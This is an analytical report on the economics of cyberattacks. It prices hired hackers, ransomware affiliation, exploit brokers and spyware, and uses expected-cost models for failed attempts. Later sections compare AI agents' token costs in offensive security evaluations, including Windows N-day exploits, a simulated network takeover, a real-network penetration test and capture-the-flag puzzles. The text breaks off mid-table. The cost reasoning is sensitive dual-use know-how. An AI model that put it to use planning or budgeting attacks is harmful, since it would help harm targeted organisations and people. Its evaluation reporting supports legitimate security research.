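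| Way of paying | Starting figure | Labour | Dollars per skilled week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage at i-Soon | $1,000 a month | one person, full time | $231 |
| Fee per Gmail account | about $500 a week per service | half a person (assumed) | about $1,000 |
| Contract for a ministry's data | $55,000 | 12 to 60 skilled weeks (assumed) | $917–4,583 |
| Legal penetration test | $1,500 a day (assumed) | one person, full time | $7,500 |

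The legal rate is 32 times i-Soon's wage, so an attacker with $50,000 could pay for 216 skilled weeks at the wage but fewer than seven at the legal rate. Neither fits the typical attacker, because only an employer with i-Soon's location and protection can hire at that wage, and most people who charge the legal rate wouldn't take the job. The contract row is probably closest for a stranger who wants a competent hacker, though its labour figures are guesses.

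Using this unit also means counting every hacker's week equally, but four people who send phishing emails can't replace one who can write a phone exploit, however long they work.

It doesn't suit payments to insiders at all. An employee can sell a password in five minutes, but the price has to cover the risk of getting caught. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and sees a one in ten chance of losing a year's pay would want at least $6,000, before counting the risk of prison. The same is true to a lesser degree of callers who impersonate staff to a company's help desk, because they need a good voice and a convincing story more than technical skill.

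### What the fee doesn't secure

A buyer first has to find a service that will do the job. In the Gmail experiment, the researchers contacted an average of more than five services for each one that attacked, and nine for each one that could log in. They also had advantages that an ordinary customer lacks. They could see from Google's records which sellers were lying, they had a native speaker to translate, and they were willing to keep paying sellers they distrusted. A customer with $383 and none of these advantages might lose the money to the first scam.

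A seller's reputation helps buyers a little. The three services that could log in had verified accounts on criminal forums, and most of the five that attacked were willing to use escrow. But sellers can delete bad reviews. Official approval doesn't prove quality either. Sichuan's provincial government named i-Soon one of its top 30 information security companies in 2021, according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024).

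i-Soon's customers regularly complained that they weren't getting what they had paid for, CPO Magazine reports. The company wasn't always sure that the services and data it was selling were still available, and its $100,000 software for spreading disinformation on the social network X was at one point "under maintenance", according to Star Tribune. In 2017, the indictment alleges, i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none of them. Yet HarfangLab credits the same company, with its crude methods, with a decade of break-ins at government bodies and phone companies around the world. It succeeded often across a long list of targets, which is little comfort to a customer who needs one particular target.

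Hired hackers may also do things nobody asked for. One i-Soon employee broke into a university that wasn't on the target list, and a supervisor dismissed it as an accident. A client who wants a quiet operation can't prevent this, and each extra victim gives investigators another chance to notice the operation.

Confidentiality is even harder to buy. i-Soon held an official Chinese secrecy qualification, but the leak still exposed its chats, customers and victims. One of the services in the Gmail experiment exposed its own customers when it announced its new Telegram channel to the researchers and 44 others with everyone's email address visible.

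## What can attackers at each budget level buy?

Few attackers can do anything with just one of these goods. An attacker also needs people to use stolen access and servers to launch exploits from. Working out what $10,000 or $1 million buys therefore means pricing whole operations, including failed ones.

### Two published scales

In 2013 the US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers. Tier I attackers use malicious code that other people wrote. Tier II attackers can write their own tools, but only for publicly known flaws. Attackers in Tiers III and IV find unknown flaws, and those in Tier IV work in larger, well-funded teams for a state or a criminal group. States in Tiers V and VI create flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery. A Tier VI state also uses spies, bribery and blackmail, and can run many such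 operations at once. The board's example of a high-tier attack was a Soviet operation, begun in the 1970s, that captured every keystroke from 16 typewriters in American diplomatic buildings.

The board said that attackers in the top two tiers can invest billions of dollars and years of work. At the low end, it reported attack kits selling for $40 to $4,000. The amount for each tier is the investment needed to become an attacker in that tier, not the price of a break-in. A state that has already spent billions may need only a few thousand dollars more to read one person's email.

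RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of operational capacity (OC) for stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The levels measure the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | one, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing |
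| OC2, opportunistic professionals | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, wiretaps |
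| OC5, top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | infrastructure and access built over decades |

An insider has far less money and expertise than the ten professionals, but already has access to the organisation's secrets. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

RAND set these levels in consultation with experts. It interviewed 32 people for the report, including six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum, and the limits are all powers of ten, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as estimates of anyone's spending. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect AI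 research secrets, reproduces the definitions unchanged.

OC4's $10 million budget is small for a staff of 100. Over a year they supply 5,200 weeks of skilled work, so the budget comes to $1,923 per person per week. At the legal testing rate of $7,500 a week assumed earlier, the same work would cost $39 million. It isn't clear from the definitions whether the budget includes wages. Either way, someone with $10 million but no organisation is not an OC4 attacker, because OC4 attackers have infrastructure and the state's help on top of the budget.

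The budget limits also jump from $10,000 to $1 million, but many of the documented prices fall between the two, including those of firewall exploits and the Vietnamese ministry's data. A scale for comparing prices needs another limit at $100,000.

### Counting the failures

The price of an attempt is less informative than the price of a success. If *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, then

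*expected cost of a bought route = (purchases + labour + infrastructure) / p*.

An attempt that costs $3,000 and works one time in ten costs $30,000 per success on average. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that the attacker can afford to keep trying. Someone who has only $3,000 gets one attempt, and nine times out of ten ends up with nothing. With enough money for *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

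*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

The formula also counts every purchase again for each attempt, but it is better to count only once those that can be reused after a failure. If *F* is the cost of the reusable purchases and *v* is the cost of everything else in one attempt, the expected cost is *F + v/p*.

The table shows what attackers can buy at five budget levels, based on the prices documented so far. These prices come from different years and include offers, asking prices and payments. The entries for the ransomware attempt and the operations against organisations depend on assumptions explained below.

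| Budget | One basket | Another basket |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | two hacked Gmail accounts, $766 | a month of phishing and an infostealer, $894 |
| $10,000 | a ransomware attempt as an affiliate, $1,387–5,477 in cash | a ransomware kit and access to one network, $8,500 |
| $100,000 | three phishing operations against a lightly guarded organisation, $78,000 | one firewall exploit at a broker's offer price, $100,000 |
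| $1 million | three phishing operations against a well-guarded organisation, $975,000 | one operation with a firewall exploit, $825,000 |
| $10 million | one-click exploit chains for iPhones and Android phones at offer prices, $4.5–6.5 million | rented spyware for 110 phones, $1.95 million at NSO's 2016 list price |

At $1,000, the victims are mostly private individuals or whoever falls for a fake login page, and the buyer can't choose a particular company to target. The firewall exploit at the $100,000 level is a strange purchase because it uses up the whole budget, leaving nothing to pay the people who would have to use it.

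### A complete ransomware attempt

Suppose an attacker joins a scheme with LockBit's terms, buys access to one company and tries to extort it. In the low case, the attacker is competent and spends little. In the high case, the attacker struggles and spends a lot. The figures for server costs, weeks of work and the chance that an attacker with access manages to encrypt the company's files are assumptions.

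| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Joining fee | $777 | $777 |
| Access to the network | $500 | $2,700 |
| Other malware and disguise | $10 | $1,500 |
| Servers | $100 | $500 |
| Labour at $1,000 a week | $1,000 (one week) | $4,000 (four weeks) |
| Total for one attempt | $2,387 | $9,477 |
| Chance of scrambling the files | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of a ransom | 7.5% | 3% |
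| Expected cost per ransom | $31,800 | $316,000 |

The 15% comes from the LockBit leak. Counting the joining fee and the $1,500 malware only once lowers the expected costs to about $22,000 and $242,000.

Whether the attack is profitable depends mostly on the size of the ransom. Excluding their one big success, LockBit's newcomers collected about $21,000 from each paying victim and kept roughly $17,000. At that rate, the attacker loses money even in the low case. With Coveware's median ransom of $325,000, an affiliate keeps $260,000, which leaves a large profit in the low case and a very small one in the high case.

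An attacker who does the work personally can leave labour out of the cash budget. In the low case, $10,000 then covers 15 attempts, which take nearly four months of work and give a 69% chance of at least one ransom. In the high case, it covers two attempts, which give a 6% chance. Both attackers buy from the same kinds of sellers, so readers can't distinguish them from a profile that gives only the budget.

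### Spying on one organisation

A spy who wants a particular organisation's email and documents can't move on to an easier victim. Suppose three hired hackers try to get in by phishing and then copy the files. The low case assumes a small charity or neglected government office and the account hackers' rate of about $1,000 a week. The high case assumes a well-guarded company and a rate of $4,583 a week, the upper estimate for i-Soon's contract work. The same team could also use a firewall exploit, which would cost $100,000 at the price Crowdfense offers for one, or $500,000 if a reseller charges five times as much. Apart from these rates and prices, the figures are assumptions.

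| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $24,000 (24 skilled weeks) | $275,000 (60 skilled weeks) |
| Software | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Servers and false identities | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of one phishing operation | $26,000 | $325,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 20% |
| Expected cost by phishing | $52,000 | $1.63 million |
| Firewall exploit | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of one operation with the exploit | $126,000 | $825,000 |
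| Chance of success | 80% | 50% |
| Expected cost with the exploit | $157,500 | $1.65 million |

Phishing costs a third as much as using an exploit against the easy target. The exploit is five times as expensive against the hard target, but the two routes cost almost the same there because each failed phishing operation wastes $325,000.

This gives a rule for when an exploit is worth buying. Let *C* be the other costs of an operation, *p₁* the chance of success without the exploit and *p₂* the chance with it. An attacker who would otherwise keep trying should pay a price *X* for the exploit only if

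*X < C(p₂/p₁ − 1)*.

The limit is $15,600 for the easy target and $487,500 for the hard one. Better defences therefore raise what a rational spy will pay for an exploit, even if the exploit is no harder to make.

An attacker can also use an exploit against more than one target while it stays secret. If an intelligence service spreads the $100,000 over seven organisations with the same firewall, the cost is about $14,300 per target, which is below the limit even for the easy target. RAND objects for a similar reason to rating an attack by what its exploit costs to buy or develop. A state that already maintains a stock of exploits pays much less than the full cost for one more operation. A newcomer would have to spend the $825,000, while a leading state might treat the same operation as routine.

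### Phones at $10 million

At the top level, $10 million, an attacker could buy phone exploits, at least at the prices brokers offer researchers. According to TrendAI, Crowdfense offers $2.5–3.5 million for an iPhone chain that works through Safari once the victim clicks, and $2–3 million for a similar chain through Chrome. Buying both would cost at most $6.5 million, leaving at least $3.5 million for a team. Zero-click chains for both iPhone and Android would cost $10–12 million, the whole budget or more.

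A customer may have to pay three to five times these offers, though, which would put even the cheaper one-click chain at $6 million to $15 million. Renting spyware is probably cheaper for a government that can get it, although known contracts were far larger than NSO's price list suggests.

The same $10 million would pay 20 people $4,583 a week each for two years. They could look for flaws themselves, but might not find one in time.

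### Taking the cheapest way in

An attacker who can afford a zero-day may still choose a simpler method. The Defense Science Board observed that the most capable states use the simplest methods that will do the job, partly to avoid exposing their best ones. Simple methods also let them pass for ordinary criminals. The board found that such methods often work. The Pentagon's own test teams were very successful at defeating its systems with tools anyone could download.

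Mass attackers have another reason to avoid new exploits. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) starts from the large fixed cost of turning a flaw into a working attack. An attacker who has already developed one exploit will put off developing another while the first still works on enough machines.

Suppose an old exploit works on 30% of the computers an attacker can reach, and a new one would work on 35%. If each percentage point is worth $5,000 and the new exploit costs $50,000, switching brings in only an extra $25,000 and isn't worth it. If people then update their software and the old exploit's share falls to 20%, switching to the same new exploit brings in an extra $75,000, which is more than its price.

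The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per software version, choose mostly flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues found all three patterns in a large set of recorded attacks. An earlier version, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), used the security company Symantec's records from more than a million computers. In those records, one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and attackers kept an exploit for two years before replacing it. How often new exploits arrived depended on how quickly the software was updating, as in the example, not on how long people had known about the flaw.

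These records are more than a decade old, and they describe attackers who don't care which computers they infect. A spy with one target can't count on that target's machines being out of date. The espionage group that attacked Ivanti's gateways began about a month after the patch came out, rather than two years, and before an advisory disclosed the flaw in April 2025. If the group worked out the flaw from the patch, it saved the price of a zero-day by working faster.

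RAND's experts scored how feasible each way of breaking in would be for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security, and they considered whether the attacker would be willing to bear the cost.

| Way in | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch available | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
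| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The score for a single zero-day rises from 2 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, but the score for patched flaws is already 4 at OC2. The extra money mainly gives the attacker alternatives when cheaper routes fail. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and access to zero-days at scale was one of the routes they disagreed on most.

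The cheapest route also depends on what the attacker wants to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about the theft of AI research ideas, and they rated spying through people as highly feasible at every level, including OC1. RAND had earlier given an amateur almost no chance of bribing an employee to help steal model weights. The difference makes sense because an employee can give away an idea in conversation, without a bribe or even knowing that anyone is collecting it, while stealing weights requires somebody to copy an enormous file.

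There is some direct evidence of a state-linked attacker economising. In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published material from an attacker's computer and attributed it to a North Korean group. TrendAI thinks the owner was more likely aligned with China, partly because they read Chinese without translation tools and were inactive on Chinese holidays. The computer held custom malware for Ivanti's gateways alongside free, publicly available tools. TrendAI infers from this mixture that the attacker had limited resources and treated exploits for edge devices as expendable. This inference is based on one computer, but it fits the other evidence.

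Labour makes up 85% to 92% of the cost of the phishing operations above, and the calculation includes no zero-days. For most budgets, this breakdown probably shows where the money goes better than a broker's price list does. An exploit's price is therefore the wrong basis for estimating the cost of attacking a target that an attacker could enter with a stolen password.

### What the budget can't settle

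Several of these baskets are available only to certain buyers. TrendAI describes Crowdfense's customers as institutional clients, and NSO sells to governments. A criminal gang with $10 million therefore can't count on being able to buy either basket at the top budget level, or the firewall exploit at $100,000. It can still hire people, bribe insiders, buy stolen access in bulk and look for a private seller. Above about $100,000, what a budget buys depends on who is spending it, and fewer prices are documented for private attackers.

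Established ransomware groups and the better criminal forums also want newcomers to have a reputation, which takes time to build. An attacker with $50,000 and three months may spend much of that time looking for someone who will do business with them.

Sanctions narrow the choice further for some buyers. Since February 2026 the United States has had sanctions on both firms that advertised $20 million for phone exploits. A company or government that relies on American banks would take a serious risk by dealing with them. The sanctions matter much less to a Russian state customer, and a gang that already launders its money has less to lose.

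The skill to operate inside a network after breaking in is the hardest thing to buy quickly. Most of the ransomware copies that LockBit's affiliates built never infected a victim. In one attack on an Ivanti gateway, described by TrendAI, the intruders stole a password stored on the gateway and used it to gain control of the victim's whole network. In another, they stole the records that keep users logged in, which let them past the second login check. The exploit did not perform either step. An attacker who lacks this skill can hire an operator, but will struggle to judge whether the operator has it.

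Some attacks need very little money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Even an OC1 attacker can afford one, but RAND's experts scored planting such devices at only 2 for OC1 and OC2, compared with 4 for OC3. Someone has to get close enough to plug the cable in. A cleaner or a disgruntled employee could do it on the first day, but an attacker abroad with $100,000 might first have to find and recruit such a person.

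States can also lend criminal groups abilities that they would never sell. The Defense Science Board warned that governments may use such groups as proxies, which gives a middle-tier group access to higher-tier methods. The group could then have a zero-day it could not afford, and an assessor who looked only at its budget would place it several tiers too low.

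## What does the same work cost when an AI model does it?

Labour accounts for most of the cost of the phishing operations priced above, and an AI model can do some kinds of hacking labour. Developers charge for each *token* the model reads or writes, a token being a fragment of text a few letters long. To attack anything, the model needs a *harness*, software that lets it run commands, shows it the results and stops it when the budget runs out. A model with a harness is called an *agent*. Most published costs are the price of the tokens an agent used.

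### Paying for the failures

An agent that fails at a task may manage it on the next run with the same instructions, because a model's output varies. To count the failures, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes using the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Irregular tests what AI models can do in cyber attacks. If *N* runs cost *c* each on average and a share *p* of them succeed, the calculation is the same as for a bought attack:

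*expected cost per success = Nc / Np = c / p*.

Irregular works through two of its own challenges, using results from a leading model that it doesn't name.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and using an N-day | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

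At $3.81 per attempt and a 1.7% success rate, a success costs $224 on average, less than the median price of a hacked Gmail account.

In the second challenge, the average successful run cost $7.15, because the agent stopped once it reached the goal. Failed runs often continued to the limit of 1,000 steps and cost about $42 each. An attacker should expect 23 failures for every success, so failures make up more than 99% of the $965 cost per success. If every successful run finished for less than $10, an attacker could stop each run at $10 and pay less than $240 per success.

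Both estimates are less precise than they appear. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of about 4.16%. If Irregular's figure came from only 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, which would put the cost per success between $190 and $38,000.

Spending the expected cost of $224 on the first challenge gives only a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs, which cost $667.

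When no run succeeds, the formula gives no answer, but the amount spent still sets a lower limit on the expected cost per success. After *n* failures, the success rate is below about *3/n* with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is more than about a third of the total spent. If testers spend $10,000 on a task without solving it, a success probably costs more than $3,300, but if they give up after $2, it might cost less than a dollar. Irregular therefore wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up.

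### When the attacker can't try again

Dividing by the success rate also assumes that a failure costs only money. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker with many targets, but a spy who wants to get into one guarded network may have only one attempt, since a failure can alert the defenders and lead them to block the way in.

Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker and ends the operation. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, fails and ends everything with probability *(1 − p)d*, or fails unnoticed and lets the attacker try again. With unlimited money, the chance of eventual success is

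*p / (p + (1 − p)d)*.

For Irregular's second challenge, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being exposed is 81% if one failure in a hundred leads to exposure and 30% if one in ten does. If every failure leads to exposure, the chance is 4%, and spending more doesn't raise it. Irregular concludes that for targets where failure risks exposure, a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more than cost.

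An attacker developing an exploit can run the target's software on a private computer and fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. Expected cost per success is therefore a good measure for exploit development, but a poor one for break-ins at guarded companies, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

### From a Windows patch to an exploit

The most detailed cost figures for exploit development come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models could turn newly published patches into exploits. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that could allow local privilege escalation. The flaws were from January and February 2026, after the models' training data cutoffs.

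For each flaw, the agent received what an attacker could have on the day of the patch, including the program files from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the source code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's public description of the flaw. The agent had a limited account on a live test machine running the vulnerable version, but no internet access. Each model had three tries at each flaw.

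The first goal was to use the flaw to crash the machine, which shows that the agent has found the flaw and can trigger it. The second was to gain full control.

| Model | Flaws it used to crash Windows | Flaws it used to gain full control |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 of 21 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 |

Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced its 18 crashes within six hours for about $2,200, or $122 each. The eight full escalations cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. If the crashes were a separate first stage not included in that sum, adding their $2,200 raises the average to $2,238 per escalation.

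The $2,000 is the average price of the exploits the agent managed to write. An attacker who needed to exploit one particular flaw might have got nothing, because Mythos Preview couldn't fully exploit 13 of the 21. More attempts might not have helped. In a separate experiment on 18 patched flaws in the Firefox browser, Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 tries at causing a crash with each flaw. It succeeded all 50 times on seven, but in an earlier round of three tries it had failed completely on four. Some flaws are easy for a given model and others may be beyond it, so an average success rate can be misleading for a chosen target.

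The Firefox experiment also tested full exploits, but the cost of that part wasn't published. Mythos Preview wrote eight in about 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 wrote two. These exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running by itself, so the agent didn't have to escape the isolation that protects a real user's computer.

An attacker with a $2,000 Windows exploit would still need a limited account on each victim's machine. Xiao and colleagues also list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate tasks that take time and money. They note that even Microsoft's automatic service takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, which leaves some time for an attack.

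### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

A zero-day costs more to develop because no patch shows where the flaw is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) contains Anthropic's first cost figures for the model. Anthropic gave most of the agents a program's source code and told them to look for a flaw, each starting from a different file. Another agent then checked their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

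| Work | Token bill | Failed runs included? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the operating system OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | yes |
| The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw | under $50 | no |
| Searching the video software FFmpeg, several hundred runs | about $10,000 | yes |
| One Linux N-day exploit | under $1,000 | no |
| Another Linux N-day exploit, combining two flaws | under $2,000 | no |

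The most serious OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues write that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would find it. Someone who set out to find the flaw with $50 would probably have failed.

The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. If only the worst flaw counts, the cost is that of the whole search, nearly $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so if there were 40 in all and an attacker could use every one, each cost about $500. But even the worst flaw could only crash a machine, so the money didn't buy control of an OpenBSD computer. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe would also be hard to turn into a working exploit.

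The two Linux exploits gave full control to someone who already had an account, and both relied on a permission that most well-secured machines turn off. Their prices exclude failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues started with 100 known flaws, from which Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked usable. More than half of its attempts to exploit these succeeded, and the researchers chose two of the best to describe. If failures cost as much as successes, including them would raise the prices to at most $2,000 and $4,000.

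Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gave an outsider full control of a server. This took several hours and no human help after the first request, but Carlini and colleagues don't report the cost. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no working remote exploit. At the OpenBSD average of $20 a run, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000. The rule for unsolved tasks would then put the expected cost of a remote Linux exploit above $20,000, and this model may have been unable to write one at any price.

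Anthropic measured its own product in both studies, and impressive results can attract customers as well as warn the public. It published digital fingerprints of some exploits for unpatched flaws, so outsiders can later confirm that it had the exploits, but not what they cost.

### Taking over a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined a later stage of an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours.

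Mythos Preview finished the test in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and two could easily be luck.

AISI gives the budget in tokens, without a dollar cost. Three successes from at most a billion tokens is at most 333 million tokens per success. Twenty hours of a human tester's time would cost $3,750 at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier. If the human always succeeds, Mythos Preview would be cheaper per success if its tokens cost less than about $11 per million on average. That average depends on how much old text the agent rereads, because developers often charge less for reread text.

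Token counts also stay meaningful for longer than dollar figures. Irregular warns that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting both tokens and dollars.

The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. Seven of its ten attempts ended without a takeover, and on a real network any of them might have exposed the attacker. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

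### An agent against ten paid testers

A test on a real network gives a better comparison with human labour. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had about ten hours to work. Those who used all of that time earned the equivalent of $1,600 for an eight-hour day, close to the daily rate assumed earlier.

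Lin and colleagues also built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate part checks the findings. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten counted, so the costs below are for ten hours at each version's average hourly cost.

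| Tester | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional, at the fee paid | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |
| Average professional, at a typical US salary | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall used mixed models and cost $59 an hour, almost exactly a tester's salary. Another version cost $18 an hour and came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals. The abstract reports both the second place and the $18 rate, which it compares with $60 for a professional.

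A count of findings gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Lin and colleagues scored findings by difficulty and severity, and the best human still beat both versions of ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten humans found a way to run their own code on Windows machines through a graphical control panel. ARTEMIS missed it because it worked poorly with graphical screens. The humans gave up on an old server that modern browsers could not open, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it from the command line.

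False reports add to the agents' cost. Five of the cheaper version's 11 findings were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook the page that follows a failed login for evidence of a successful login. If each finding takes a person an hour to check, at $60 an hour, checking all 11 costs $660, more than three times the token bill. This raises the cost per valid finding from $30 to about $140.

The university's computer staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The prices therefore cover finding flaws with the owner's cooperation, and a criminal would also have had to evade the staff. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better for the same money.

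### When to give up on a run

A tester who gives an agent too few tokens may conclude that it can't do something it could have done with more. AISI limits its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of these tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

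A larger token budget makes the most difference on long tasks. AISI estimated the length of task that the best current models complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14.

AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with how long the task takes a person. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions and a week's work uses billions. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, an hour's work would cost a few dollars and a week's work would cost thousands. The cost for a week is close to the $7,500 assumed for a week of legal testing, so agents may not be much cheaper than people for the longest jobs. However, the pattern varies a lot between tasks, and newer models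 may need fewer tokens.

An attacker therefore has to decide how much to spend before giving up on a run. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) examined this decision using Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a piece of text in a small test system, and the agent has to break in to read it. Every model tried each puzzle three times, with a spending limit on each try.

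| Model | Limit per try | Tries solved | Tries refused or blocked | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $0.48 |
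| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | none |

The last column shows each model's total bill divided by its number of successful tries. Kassianik and colleagues' figures are three times as high, such as $1.16 for GPT-5.5, because they divide the bill for all three rounds by the average number of puzzles solved in one round. The bills must cover all three rounds, because another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, cost $64.58. With its limit of $0.75 per try, one round of 39 puzzles could have cost at most about $29.

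Raising the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 added about 12 successes and $18.45 to the bill. Each extra success cost roughly $1.50, compared with $0.34 for the earlier ones. Stopping early and trying another puzzle is therefore cheaper, though an attacker who needs a particular puzzle solved may have to pay for the longer run.

DeepSeek v4 Flash is also an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It solved fewer puzzles than GPT-5.5 but cost only nine cents more per success at the same limit. Cybench puzzles are much smaller than real targets, and some models may have seen solutions during training because the puzzles are public. The result therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek v4 Flash could write a Windows exploit for a similar price.

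### What the token bill leaves out

Token bills don't include the cost of the people who set up and check the work. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up the two Linux exploits, which had cost less than $3,000 in tokens altogether. Three days of a specialist's time at $1,500 a day would cost $4,500. An attacker wouldn't need the write-up, but might need the specialist to adapt an exploit that works on only one configuration of Linux.

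The bills also exclude the cost of building the harness, which can matter as much as the model. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, but only two when run in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent. Someone without a good harness will get fewer successes for the same tokens. A skilled group may do better than the testers did. Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS for anyone to use.

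Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now produce these exploits with "no specialized expertise". Carlini and colleagues offer some support, reporting that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for remote exploits in the evening and had a complete, working one by the next morning. But these engineers worked at the company that built the model, so their experience is weak evidence about what an outside customer could do.

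The cost of checking the results depends on what is being checked. Running an exploit on a test machine shows whether it gives full control, as it is supposed to, and a tool can automatically confirm memory errors like the FFmpeg flaw. Mistakes in a program's logic are harder to check because nothing crashes and someone has to know what the program should have done. Anthropic paid outside specialists to examine the reports it planned to send to software makers. The specialists agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

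The table adds some of this work to the cost of the eight Windows exploits. It assumes two weeks to build the harness and half a day to check each exploit, all at $1,500 a day.

| | First batch of eight | Next batch of eight |
|---|---|---|
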